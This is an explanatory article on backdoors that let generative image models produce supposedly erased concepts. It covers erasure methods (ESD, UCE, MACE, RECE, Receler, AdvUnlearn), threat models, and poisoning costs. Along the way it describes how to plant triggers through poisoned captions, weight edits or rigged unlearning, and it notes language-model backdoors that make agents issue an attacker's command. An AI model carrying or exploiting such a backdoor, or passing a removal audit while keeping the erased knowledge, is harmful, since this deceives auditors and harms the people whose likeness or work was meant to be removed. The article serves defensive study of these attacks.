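# Backdoors that survive concept erasure and machine unlearning in generative models

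## How generative models are made to forget, and what a backdoor is

Concept erasure changes a trained image model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as a named person, a kind of object, an artist's style or nudity. It is one form of machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. The target is the concept or knowledge that the developer wants to remove. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in image models, then applied six published erasure methods, and found that a trigger could often still make a model produce the supposedly erased concept.

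### How a text-to-image model works

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. In training, the developer mixes random noise into images and adjusts the network until it estimates that noise well. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step, often for about 50 steps, until an image is left.

Most erasure research uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of such models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides the model into three parts. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller array of numbers and expands the finished array back into pixels, so the steps in between take less computation. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The denoising network predicts the noise. In older versions of Stable Diffusion, this network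 is a U-Net, which shrinks the image and then enlarges it again.

The prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. Each layer has a key matrix and a value matrix, which convert the prompt's vectors into keys and values. The layer compares each region of the unfinished image with the keys to determine which words are relevant there, then uses the values to add those words' content to the region. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, call these layers "a gateway to the prompt". They examined the network as it generated two similar cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, while self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another, contributed both times. Some of the model's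 knowledge of cars therefore lies outside the cross-attention layers.

The usual notation for the network's output is ε(x, t, c): the noise it predicts in the image x at step t under the prompt c. (Strictly, x is the compressed image and c the encoded prompt.) Training minimises the average squared gap between this prediction and the noise n that the developer really added:

average of ‖n − ε(x, t, c)‖²

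The network also learns to predict noise with an empty prompt, written ∅. That unconditional prediction, ε(x, t, ∅), matters because Stable Diffusion does not use the prompted prediction as it stands. It uses a combination known as classifier-free guidance:

ε(x, t, ∅) + α · (ε(x, t, c) − ε(x, t, ∅)), with α greater than 1

The difference in the parentheses is the prompt's effect on the picture, and α amplifies it. When α is 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary prompted prediction. Several erasure methods shrink, redirect or reverse this effect for one chosen prompt.

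### Why developers erase after training

An alternative is to leave the unwanted images out of the training data. The makers of Stable Diffusion trained version 2.0 on data filtered to exclude explicit images, and the training took 150,000 hours of processor time. Gandikota and colleagues ran the 4,703 prompts of a benchmark of inappropriate requests through this version and the unfiltered version 1.4. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a drop of a little under half. Some users also complained that picture quality had dropped.

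Retraining also scales badly. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) points out that problems with a large model keep turning up after release, and that a developer can't train a new model for each one. A filter on the outputs is easy to add, but once the model is public, users can switch it off, as anyone with the code could do with the filter in the first Stable Diffusion release. Erasure changes the model's weights, so the published model includes the change.

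Most methods follow one principle, which *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as mapping the target to a fixed generic concept, or to an empty prompt. Write c_e for a prompt that names the target and c_n for a neutral one. The developer fine-tunes the model until

ε_new(x, t, c_e) ≈ ε_old(x, t, c_n)

and a request for a Van Gogh then produces a painting by nobody in particular.

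### Erasing a concept and deleting records

Machine unlearning was originally meant to undo the influence of particular records on a trained model. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and researchers have often read it as covering models trained on those data. Lawyers still dispute that reading, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) call this original task data unlearning and give it a clear standard of success, a model retrained from scratch without the records.

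Concept erasure has no such standard, because nobody can list the records that taught a model what nudity looks like. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. Deleting every copyrighted picture of the character may still leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue would certainly remove Spiderman, but it would also remove a great deal else. Even perfect deletion of the chosen records doesn't guarantee what the model will output, since it can combine what remains into something very similar.

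In practice, developers judge concept erasure by prompting the model for the target concept and checking the outputs. This is a reasonable test of the prompts they try, but it can miss a backdoor because triggers are designed to be prompts that developers wouldn't think to try.

### The forget set and the retain set

Both jobs share a mathematical form. The forget set, D_f, holds the examples that the unlearning run should remove, and the retain set, D_r, holds those it should preserve. In the formulation that Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

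forget loss on D_f + λ · retain loss on D_r

The forget loss is low when the model gives the intended replacement answer, such as a refusal or a generic picture, on the forget set. The retain loss is low when the model still does well on everything else the developer listed. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss.

In the strictest setting, the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set, and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning as retraining on the retain set alone. Practice is looser, since Liu and colleagues observe that the forget set need not come from the training data and that developers may write or generate examples to represent a general idea. For image models, the forget set can be as small as a short description of the target, which is all that Gandikota and colleagues' method needs because the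 model generates its own examples.

An experiment by Alberti and colleagues shows why the objective needs both terms. They took a diffusion model trained on 30,000 celebrity portraits and tried to make it forget six faces, one at a time. To measure forgetting, they added noise to the face, let the model remove it, and scored how closely the result resembled the original. The score was 0.87 before unlearning. Further training on the other portraits alone, which amounts to using only the retain term, left it at 0.87. Training the model only to get the chosen face wrong lowered the score to 0.02 but severely degraded the model's images, whose distance from real ones, by a standard measure, rose from 30.3 to 334.3. Their own loss, which combines the two aims, lowered the resemblance score to 0.36 and brought the distance from real images to 25.1, slightly better than before unlearning.

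Both terms are averages over chosen examples, so the objective does not penalize what the model does with an input that resembles none of them. Erasure does affect related wordings, but unevenly. *AEGIS* (2026) compares noise predictions before and after erasing nudity. The predictions changed a lot for some related wordings but barely for others, which the model still treated much as before.

### Backdoors, triggers and poisoning

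Suppose that someone wants a nonsense word to make an image model draw a bird. At the start the word means nothing to the model. So this person publishes pictures of birds online with captions that contain the nonsense word where "bird" should be, and a developer later gathers them up with millions of honest pairs. Planting misleading examples in training data in this way is data poisoning. The model learns from the false captions just as it learns from the true ones, and in the end

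ε(x, t, nonsense word) ≈ ε(x, t, "bird")

The nonsense word is now a trigger, and its link to birds is a backdoor. Someone can create this link by poisoning the training data or by editing the model's weights directly. The model still produces what users ask for when they request a bird or a dog on a beach.

The tie between the nonsense word and birds does no harm while the model draws birds for everyone. It matters once a second developer, unaware of the nonsense word, erases "bird" from the model. If the tie survives the erasure, it is what Braun and colleagues, who used birds as one of their test targets, call an erasure evasion backdoor. Such a backdoor has to do three things at once.

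The backdoor must leave ordinary outputs alone, or the developer will notice that something is wrong with the model. Braun and colleagues check this by prompting for concepts that the erasure should have kept and counting how often a classifier recognises them. The erasure must also look successful. When the prompt names the target openly, the classifier should recognise the target in only a small share of outputs, a measure called the target accuracy. Finally, the trigger must bring the target back. The attack success rate is the share of outputs made with the trigger in the prompt that the classifier recognises as the target.

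These figures mean little unless they are compared with those of a clean erased model, which was never poisoned but has had the same erasure. Perfect erasure can score above zero. In the bird test, the classifier has to assign every image to one of ten classes, so Braun and colleagues count 10% as perfect erasure.

*Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets the same three requirements for language models, in a setting where the attacker tampers with the unlearning run itself. It explains that the requirements are hard to meet together because a question with the trigger and the same question without it are nearly identical text, yet the model has to answer the first and appear ignorant of the second. A similar conflict arises in the image case. "Bird" and the nonsense word lead to the same pictures, so an erasure that ruined the model's ability to draw birds would ruin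 the trigger too.

### Removing a concept and blocking the route to it

Whether the nonsense word still works after the erasure therefore depends on whether the erasure destroyed the model's ability to draw birds or only cut the link between that ability and the word "bird". *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. You can't distinguish them with an ordinary prompt, because either way the model returns a coherent picture with no bird in it, much as it does for a random string of letters.

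Lu and colleagues erased ten kinds of object and three art styles by several methods, then tried to make the erased models produce them by means other than an ordinary prompt. In one test, an optimiser searched for an artificial word vector that would make the erased model draw the target. In another, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the picture. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the requested concept, for four of the methods.

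| What the erasure changes | Target named openly | Input found by search | Picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention weights, by direct formula (UCE) | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| Cross-attention weights, by fine-tuning (ESD-x) | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| Weights fine-tuned against prompts found by attack (STEREO) | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
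| Weights pushed to make the target unlikely (gradient ascent) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All four methods succeeded by the measure in the first column, but the second column shows that the target was still largely recoverable in two of them. Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD-x in a 2023 paper, where they said that even a user with access to the weights could not circumvent its erasure. Gandikota also co-authored the later tests.

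A search powerful enough to invent a new word vector might be supplying the concept rather than finding it in the model. The gradient-ascent row counts against this, since the same search recovered almost nothing there. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because that model had also become much worse at drawing unrelated things. Developers keep using methods that only block the route to a concept because the two methods that resisted the search best also did the most damage to the model's other outputs, as the last column shows.

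*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* reaches a similar result by working backwards from images of an erased concept. It finds starting points from which the erased model would produce those images, and shows that they are still plausible outputs of the model. This fits the view of Bogen and colleagues, who class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression, which makes unwanted outputs less likely but may leave the information in the weights.

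A backdoor is another way to make the model generate the target concept, but nobody has to search for it because the attacker built it in advance and knows the trigger. Blocking the word "bird" does not remove it. For Lu and colleagues, true removal ideally means that the model no longer generates the concept under any circumstances. A model that draws a bird for the nonsense word fails that standard, even if it never draws one when asked for a bird by name.

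## Working out who could have planted a trigger, and when

A developer who wants to erase the concept "bird" from a downloaded model often knows little about its history. Someone may have published misleading captions before training began, altered the weights afterwards, or tampered with the erasure. The model's history determines which of these attacks are possible and which checks could still detect them.

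Security researchers call this kind of description a threat model. It covers what the attacker can access and whom they have to fool.

| Threat model | Attacker's access | Time of the attack | Who is honest | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | Can publish images and captions, but can't reach the training run or the weights | Before training | The developer, and whoever later erases the target | A trigger in a model the attacker never handled |
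| Altered upload | Has the weights of a trained model, but not its training data | After training, before erasure | The third party that downloads the model, erases the target and deploys the result | A way to get the target out of the third party's service |
| Backdoored unlearning | Controls the whole unlearning run, including the forget set | During unlearning | The people who asked for the removal, and customers who trust the provider's claim | A model that passes as compliant but can still recover the knowledge |
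| Deletion-request attack | Can contribute training data and later ask for its deletion | Before training, and again during unlearning | The provider that trains the model and carries out the request | A backdoor that becomes active after the provider has tested the model |

### Poisoned pages on the open web

Suppose a man puts photographs of a film star on several hundred web pages, captioned with a nonsense word. A crawler collects the pages for a public dataset, and a developer trains an image model on it. A company that runs an image service then downloads the model and, at the film star's request, erases the concept of her from it. Everyone except the man has acted honestly, but a user who knows the word may still be able to generate pictures of her.

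The company will struggle to find a clean reference model, a copy the attacker never affected, because the developer's own release already contains the backdoor. An older version might work. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes updating an existing model with newly collected data as common practice, because training from scratch is so expensive.

If the dataset is public, the company can also look through it. The poisoned captions don't contain the star's name, so the company would have to search for images of her face and then look for unfamiliar words in the captions. The company can trust its own forget set, but checking it won't help because the trigger isn't in it. Once the service is running, the company can watch for prompts that cause unusual activity inside the network. Braun and colleagues found that this could separate most triggered prompts from ordinary ones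 in one of their tests.

### An altered model on a hub

An attacker who doesn't want to wait for a crawler can download an open model and alter its weights so that the nonsense word makes it generate images of the film star. The attacker then uploads the altered model to a model hub, a website where people share trained models. A start-up downloads it, erases the star from the model and opens an image service to the public.

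This is the main case that Braun and colleagues study. The altered model must still draw the star normally before the erasure, or the start-up may notice something odd. Users type the trigger on purpose, perhaps after getting it from the attacker, whereas in many backdoor attacks an unsuspecting person activates the backdoor. The trigger therefore has to be hard to guess, but it doesn't have to look innocent.

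A clean reference model usually exists in this case, because the original developer's release is still available. The start-up can compare the two sets of weights, although Braun and colleagues found that this exposed the cross-attention variant much more clearly than the text-encoder and full-network variants. It would be simpler to apply the erasure to the original release and ignore the upload. Searching the developer's training data would not help, because the attacker never touched it, and the start-up wrote the forget set itself. The start-up can still monitor prompts while the model is in use.

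### A provider who rigs the unlearning run

Suppose a publisher demands that a company remove a series of novels from its language model. The company runs an unlearning procedure but tampers with part of the forget set, so the model still answers questions about the novels when a prompt contains the trigger. The company then announces that it has complied. The publisher asks the model about the plots, gets empty or irrelevant answers, and is satisfied.

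Shang and colleagues assume this attacker has access to the data, the model and the training objective. They also consider an outsider who takes an openly released model, runs a rigged unlearning process on it, and publishes the result as a safer version. Both attackers rely on businesses building on the model because they trust that someone has already removed the dangerous or private material.

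The most important evidence here is the forget set, which is held by the suspect, the provider. An auditor can ask for it, along with the retain set and the original model, and repeat the unlearning independently. But a dishonest provider could hand over a clean forget set and keep the poisoned one private, so it is safer to deploy the model from the auditor's run than the one the provider released. If the provider started from an open model, a customer can run the unlearning and deploy the result without the provider's help. Prompt monitoring protects customers only if they host the model themselves, since otherwise the provider controls the logs.

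### A contributor who asks for deletion

The deletion-request attack exploits the right to have one's data removed. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) observe in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* that the same person can contribute training data, request its deletion and use the finished model, and that an attacker who has more of these roles is generally more dangerous.

*ReVeil* (2025) describes a version in which a contributor submits poisoned examples that teach the model a trigger, together with camouflage examples that suppress its effect. The contributor can prepare both without access to the model. The provider trains the model, tests it for poisoning, finds nothing and deploys it. The contributor then asks the provider to delete the camouflage examples, as any user may do with their own data. When the provider complies, it restores the backdoor.

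*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) achieves a similar effect with correctly labelled images, which a search for labelling errors would miss. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025), the backdoor works from the start, and the attacker later requests the deletion of the poisoned examples to remove the evidence. Shang and colleagues report that other researchers have used malicious requests to implant a trigger outright, but that this work had not reached generative models. The triggers in these experiments cause wrong predictions and don't bring back erased concepts, so they are only indirect evidence about concept erasure in image generators.

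The provider is well placed to investigate because it has the training data, the deletion request and the model from before the deletion. Liu, Ye and colleagues recommend checking that the data named in a request were in the training set. This would stop requests that name invented examples, but not requests to delete camouflage data, because the provider did train on those data. The provider should therefore also repeat its backdoor tests after the deletion and look at what else the same contributor submitted.

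### The cost of poisoning a web-scale dataset

Web poisoning needs the least access, so its feasibility matters most to anyone using a model trained on scraped data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out its cost in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some addresses are on expired domains. Anyone who buys one of these domains can serve a different image to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

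At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its approximately 400 million listed images. Researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which let a developer compare each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. These checks detect an image that was swapped later, but not one that was already misleading when the maintainer listed it.

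Buying expired domains is of limited use for planting an erasure evasion backdoor, because the buyer controls the pictures but not the captions, which are fixed in the list, and so can't add a nonsense word. An attacker who wants one has to publish new pages and hope that a later crawl includes them. Shan and colleagues consider this realistic because dataset makers do little filtering beyond removing pairs whose captions fit the picture badly. That filter might still catch some captions that contain a nonsense word.

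An attacker seems to need only a small number of examples. Shan and colleagues found that more than 92% of the concepts in a dataset of 600 million image-caption pairs each appeared in the captions of fewer than 0.04% of the images. An attacker therefore only has to outweigh the correctly labelled examples of one concept, not the whole dataset. Shan and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 plainly mislabelled pictures to make a model draw the wrong thing for a common word, or fewer than 100 pictures optimised for the purpose. A nonsense word might need fewer still because it has no correctly labelled examples to outweigh, but the study corrupted ordinary words and did not plant triggers.

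*Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) planted triggers by fine-tuning two versions of Stable Diffusion on partly poisoned data. With 1% of the training pairs poisoned, the trigger worked 90 to 91% of the time on a dataset of everyday objects. On celebrity portraits, it worked 64% of the time in one version and 98% in the other. However, an attacker could cheaply poison only a far smaller share of a web-scale dataset.

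Backdoors have also been planted in language models with much smaller shares of poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

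Souly and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models that run commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and kept all later training clean. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking piece of text, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Both figures rose with model size, so larger models may be more vulnerable.

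However, clean training of this kind doesn't try to remove anything in particular, so a backdoor can survive it more easily than an erasure aimed at the target. Braun and colleagues tested a data-planted backdoor against erasure, and it often survived, but they poisoned a much larger share of the data than the share whose cost Carlini and colleagues estimated. None of these experiments shows that poisoning a few hundred web pages can plant a trigger that survives erasure. An altered upload is the more immediate worry for anyone downloading models from a hub, because the attacker doesn't depend on a crawler collecting poisoned pages and can test the backdoor before publishing it.

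There appears to be no publicly documented case of an erasure evasion backdoor outside a laboratory. Braun and colleagues report none, and say they aim to expose the weakness before anyone exploits it. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought expired domains to poison two image datasets. The one suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator serving advertisements. This is only mildly reassuring, because a working backdoor is hard to notice.

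### Targets that return without a backdoor

Erased material can also come back when nobody has planted anything. Someone can search for an adversarial prompt that makes the erased model produce the target. Lu and colleagues did this with artificial word vectors, and *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* used the same approach to recover targets from models erased with seven different methods. In relearning, someone fine-tunes the erased model on part of the forget set, which can also bring back forgotten material outside that part (*Erase or Hide?*, 2025). In accidental resurgence, the target returns after a user fine-tunes the model on harmless, unrelated data.

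Any of these can happen to a clean erased model, so the target's return doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) similarly distinguishes attacks that need preparation before the unlearning from its own, which needs none. The difference affects what a company can prevent. It can block relearning by keeping the weights private, and users of an ordinary text box can't enter an artificial word vector, though they can still enter a trigger.

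### Why an attacker wouldn't just keep the original

Someone with full access to the weights could save a copy before the erasure. The copy would draw the film star on request, without needing a trigger that the erasure might remove. An attacker who only wants the pictures and has a computer to make them on therefore doesn't need a backdoor. If the model was openly released, the attacker doesn't even need to save a copy in advance, because the original is still available to download.

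The backdoor becomes useful to the attacker when somebody else runs the model. The attacker can't replace the weights on the start-up's servers, but anyone with the trigger can make those servers generate pictures of the film star. The start-up is then responsible for those pictures, even though it has told her that its service can no longer produce pictures of her.

In backdoored unlearning, the provider has the original model and may use it privately, but can't offer it to the publisher as proof that the novels were removed, or sell it to a customer who requires such proof. The backdoored model can pass the tests behind a certificate of removal while still giving the novels to people who know the trigger, which harms those who rely on the certificate. The objection that the attacker already has the original doesn't apply in the same way to web poisoning and deletion requests, because these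 attacks work even on a private model whose weights the attacker has never had.

A defender can use the same reasoning to decide how much effort to spend. Someone who erases a concept from a model for private use and writes all the prompts has little to fear from a nonsense word they will never type, though they could type an ordinary-looking trigger, like the one Hu and colleagues tested, by chance. A company that opens the model to the public, or passes it on with a promise about what it can't produce, has much more reason to find out where the weights came from.

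## Choosing an erasure method: what each one changes and what it can miss

Kim and Qi list about 20 methods that erase a concept from an image model by changing its weights, and Braun and colleagues tested six of them against planted triggers. ESD, UCE and MACE change what the model does when a prompt names the target concept. The other three, RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn, also search the edited model for other inputs that still produce the target and remove those too.

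Braun and colleagues also ran each erasure on a clean model, which shows how much it harms the model's ability to generate other concepts. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised a celebrity or an object that the erasure should have left alone.

| Method | Part of the model it changes | Searches for leftover routes | Other celebrities | Other objects |
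|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | None | No | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| ESD | Cross-attention layers, or the rest of the denoising network | No | 83.9 | 88.8 |
| UCE | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | No | 91.4 | 93.0 |
| MACE | Cross-attention layers, through small adapters | No | 91.3 | 85.0 |
| RECE | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | Yes | 70.9 | 86.9 |
| Receler | New modules placed after each cross-attention layer | Yes | 67.4 | 84.7 |
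| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Yes | 91.7 | 93.2 |

These costs depend on how hard the developer pushes the erasure, and Braun and colleagues adjusted some of the methods for their tests.

### ESD: steering away from the target

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from an aim about probabilities. The more strongly the old model associates an image x with the target prompt c_e, the less often the new model should generate that image:

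P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c_e | x)^η

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule rewrites P_old(c_e | x) in terms of how likely the image is with and without the prompt. A diffusion model's noise predictions correspond to gradients of log probabilities, so the aim becomes a rule about noise:

ε_new(x, t, c_e) ≈ ε_old(x, t, ∅) − η · (ε_old(x, t, c_e) − ε_old(x, t, ∅))

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with the plus sign changed to a minus. ESD therefore trains the model to move away from the target whenever the prompt names it, which is why researchers call the technique negative guidance.

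At each training step, the model being edited partly denoises an image for the target prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that image, once with the prompt and once without it. The developer combines the two predictions using the formula and adjusts the edited model to match the result.

The method has two versions: ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes only the other layers of the denoising network. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase Van Gogh's style, the style disappeared from pictures whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles hardly changed. ESD-u also removed parts of his style from pictures in many other artists' styles. The researchers recommend ESD-u for nudity, which the original model often produces for prompts that don't mention it. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*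 (2025) mainly uses ESD-x in its comparisons because ESD-u can badly damage the concepts that should remain.

ESD's objective covers only the target's prompt. It has no retain term, so it easily removes too much. If someone has tied a nonsense word to the target, ESD affects that word only through the weights the two prompts share.

The objective also doesn't guarantee that the target stays erased when a prompt names it. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) found that erased concepts return when an image is generated from certain random starting noises. They took prompts that had produced nothing forbidden with a benchmark's fixed noise and changed only the noise. The concept came back in up to 55% of the images, depending on the erasure method. They argue that erasure rarely trains on the noises where the concept still appears, because a run is short and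 draws its noise at random. Giving those noises more weight cut the return of nudity by 67% on average across four methods.

### UCE: rewriting cross-attention by formula

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace training with a calculation. UCE, their method, edits the key and value matrices in each cross-attention layer. Take one such matrix, W_old, and write c_e for the target's vector, c_a for the vector of a harmless anchor, and c_r for each concept to retain. UCE chooses the new matrix W that minimises

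sum over targets of ‖W c_e − W_old c_a‖² + sum over retained concepts of ‖W c_r − W_old c_r‖²

The first sum makes the matrix treat the target as it used to treat the anchor. For an artist the anchor might be the word "art", and for nudity an empty prompt. The second sum keeps the retained concepts where they were. Both sums are quadratic in W, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

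W = (Σ W_old c_a c_eᵀ + Σ W_old c_r c_rᵀ) (Σ c_e c_eᵀ + Σ c_r c_rᵀ)⁻¹

The whole edit takes less than a minute and does little harm to other content until the list of targets grows long. Erasing 100 artists lowered a score for how well pictures match their prompts from 31.3 to 30.1. Erasing 500 lowered it to 21.1 and made the pictures clearly less realistic by a standard measure.

UCE works on a list of vectors, and its effect on any other vector depends on how much that vector overlaps with those on the list. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that still draws jeeps after "car" has been erased, because the edited layers have no mechanism for identifying a jeep as a car. A trigger is harder still, since its wording may be unrelated to the target.

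### MACE: adapters and segmentation masks

MACE (mass concept erasure) erases many concepts at once. *MACE* (2024) shows it removing a politician's likeness and a painter's style from the same model. Braun and colleagues summarise the method's three stages.

MACE first uses a closed-form edit, similar to UCE's, to remove traces of the target from the vectors for the other words in a prompt. These traces exist because a text encoder mixes information between neighbouring words, so in "a photo of Morgan Freeman on a beach" the vectors for the other words carry some information about him. Second, the developer generates pictures of the target and uses a segmentation model to mark the region it occupies in each one. For each target, MACE then trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to reduce the attention from those regions to the target's name. Third, another closed-form calculation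 merges the adapters into the model and limits interference between them.

This allows up to 100 erasures, but *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that the method takes a lot of computation because each target needs its own adapter. It also can't be used on image models that generate a picture piece by piece instead of by removing noise. The masks show where the target appears in a picture, but the training lowers attention only to the target's own name, not to a trigger such as a nonsense word that produces the same face.

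### Methods that search for what is left

Meng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Miner*, explain why a list of prompts can't be enough. The chance that a model produces the target e is an average over every prompt c that someone might type:

p(e) = Σ p(c) · p(e | c) ≤ p(e | c*)

Here c* is the prompt most likely to produce the target. An erasure trained on a list of prompts lowers only some of the terms in the sum. Meng and colleagues therefore search for c* itself and remove it. Another prompt then becomes the most likely to produce the target, so they repeat the process until the worst input they can find no longer produces it.

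A trigger is easy to overlook because almost nobody types it. Its p(c) is therefore close to zero, and the average in the formula can look excellent even if the trigger produces the target every time. The worst case on the right-hand side avoids this problem, provided the search can find the worst prompt. RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn all search for bad inputs, but in different places.

RECE begins with a UCE edit. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that UCE left a lot behind. On 4,703 risky prompts, a detector counted 646 nude body parts in the original model's pictures and 186 after UCE. They then asked whether some other vector c′ could make the edited matrices respond as the original ones did to the target:

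minimise over c′: Σ ‖W_new c′ − W_old c_e‖² + λ‖c′‖²

The sum runs over the key and value matrices. This problem also has a closed-form solution, and the resulting vector, c′, made the edited model draw nudity again. RECE erases c′ with another UCE edit, searches again, and repeats the cycle a few times. The whole process takes about three seconds. The count of nude body parts fell to 66.

The λ term keeps c′ short. Without it, erasing c′ badly damaged the model's pictures of unrelated things. Gong and colleagues prove that erasing a zero vector would leave unrelated concepts unchanged, so they favour vectors close to zero. Even with this protection, RECE lowered scores on other celebrities by more than 20 points in Braun and colleagues' tests, although it lowered scores on other objects much less.

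Receler leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small module, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. Together, the erasers are 0.37% of the size of the denoising network. The developer alternates between training the erasers with ESD's negative guidance and learning extra vectors to counteract them. These vectors are added to the target's prompt and trained to make the edited network predict the same noise as the original network did for the target. To protect other content, Huang and colleagues use the attention maps to locate where the target would appear in the picture, and penalise the erasers for changing anything outside that area. This protection was far from complete, as the table shows.

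Receler's search compares noise predictions, which depend on the whole network, while RECE's compares only keys and values. But the published version of Receler's search always starts from the target's own prompt and adds to it, so it may miss a trigger that works without the target's name. Braun and colleagues note that the developer can't merge Receler's erasers into the model's weights, so anyone who receives the files could leave the erasers out.

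AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder. Its outer loop applies ESD's objective, and its inner loop searches for adversarial prompts that still make the model generate the target concept. Training against these prompts made ordinary images worse, so *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) adds a retain term based on a separate set of harmless prompts. The paper reports that editing the text encoder resisted adversarial prompts better than editing the denoising network, and that developers can use the finished encoder in other diffusion models.

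The drawback is that the network that draws the pictures hasn't changed. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, attacked a model from which AdvUnlearn had erased Van Gogh's style. Five attacks that search for prompts succeeded at most 2% of the time. An attack that learns an artificial word vector succeeded 44% of the time, and one that uses no text succeeded 68% of the time. Anyone who holds the weights could also put the original text encoder back.

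### The four places where the tie can sit

Braun and colleagues tested four variants of the erasure evasion backdoor, which differ in where the attacker plants the tie between trigger and target.

- The data variant (which they call data) is a form of web poisoning. The tie enters through captions in the training data, and the attacker needs no access to the model.
- The text-encoder variant (surface) changes only the text encoder, so that it gives a prompt with the trigger nearly the same vectors as a prompt with the target's name.
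- The cross-attention variant (shallow) changes only the key and value matrices. It is a UCE edit turned to a different purpose, with the trigger in the place of the concept to erase and the target in the place of the anchor.
- The full-network variant (deep) adjusts all the layers of the denoising network together and leaves the text encoder as it was.

The full-network variant is Braun and colleagues' own invention. The attacker trains the poisoned model until its noise prediction for the trigger matches the clean model's prediction for the target:

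ε_poisoned(x, t, trigger) ≈ ε_clean(x, t, target)

The training also keeps the predictions for an empty prompt close to the clean model's, and in the celebrity tests it did the same for prompts that named other celebrities. The formula doesn't specify which layers should link the trigger to the target. It only requires the final predictions to match, whereas the other two weight-based variants make the trigger resemble the target at one particular point inside the model.

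### A three-word model

A toy example shows how UCE can leave a trigger in place and how RECE can then find it. The model is a single matrix with three possible inputs: the target e1, the trigger e2, and a harmless anchor e3. These inputs are vectors at right angles to one another, each with one 1 and two 0s. If the matrix outputs e1, the model draws the target.

| Stage | Output for e1 (target) | Output for e2 (trigger) | Output for e3 (anchor) |
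|---|---|---|---|
| Clean matrix (the identity) | e1 | e2 | e3 |
| After poisoning | e1 | e1 | e3 |
| After a UCE edit | e3 | e1 | e3 |
| After RECE's search and second edit | e3 | e3 | e3 |

The developer doesn't know about e2 and uses UCE to make the model treat e1 like e3. Because e2 is at right angles to e1, the edit doesn't affect e2, which still leads to the target. A prompt that names the target now produces an image of the anchor, so the erasure appears to have worked.

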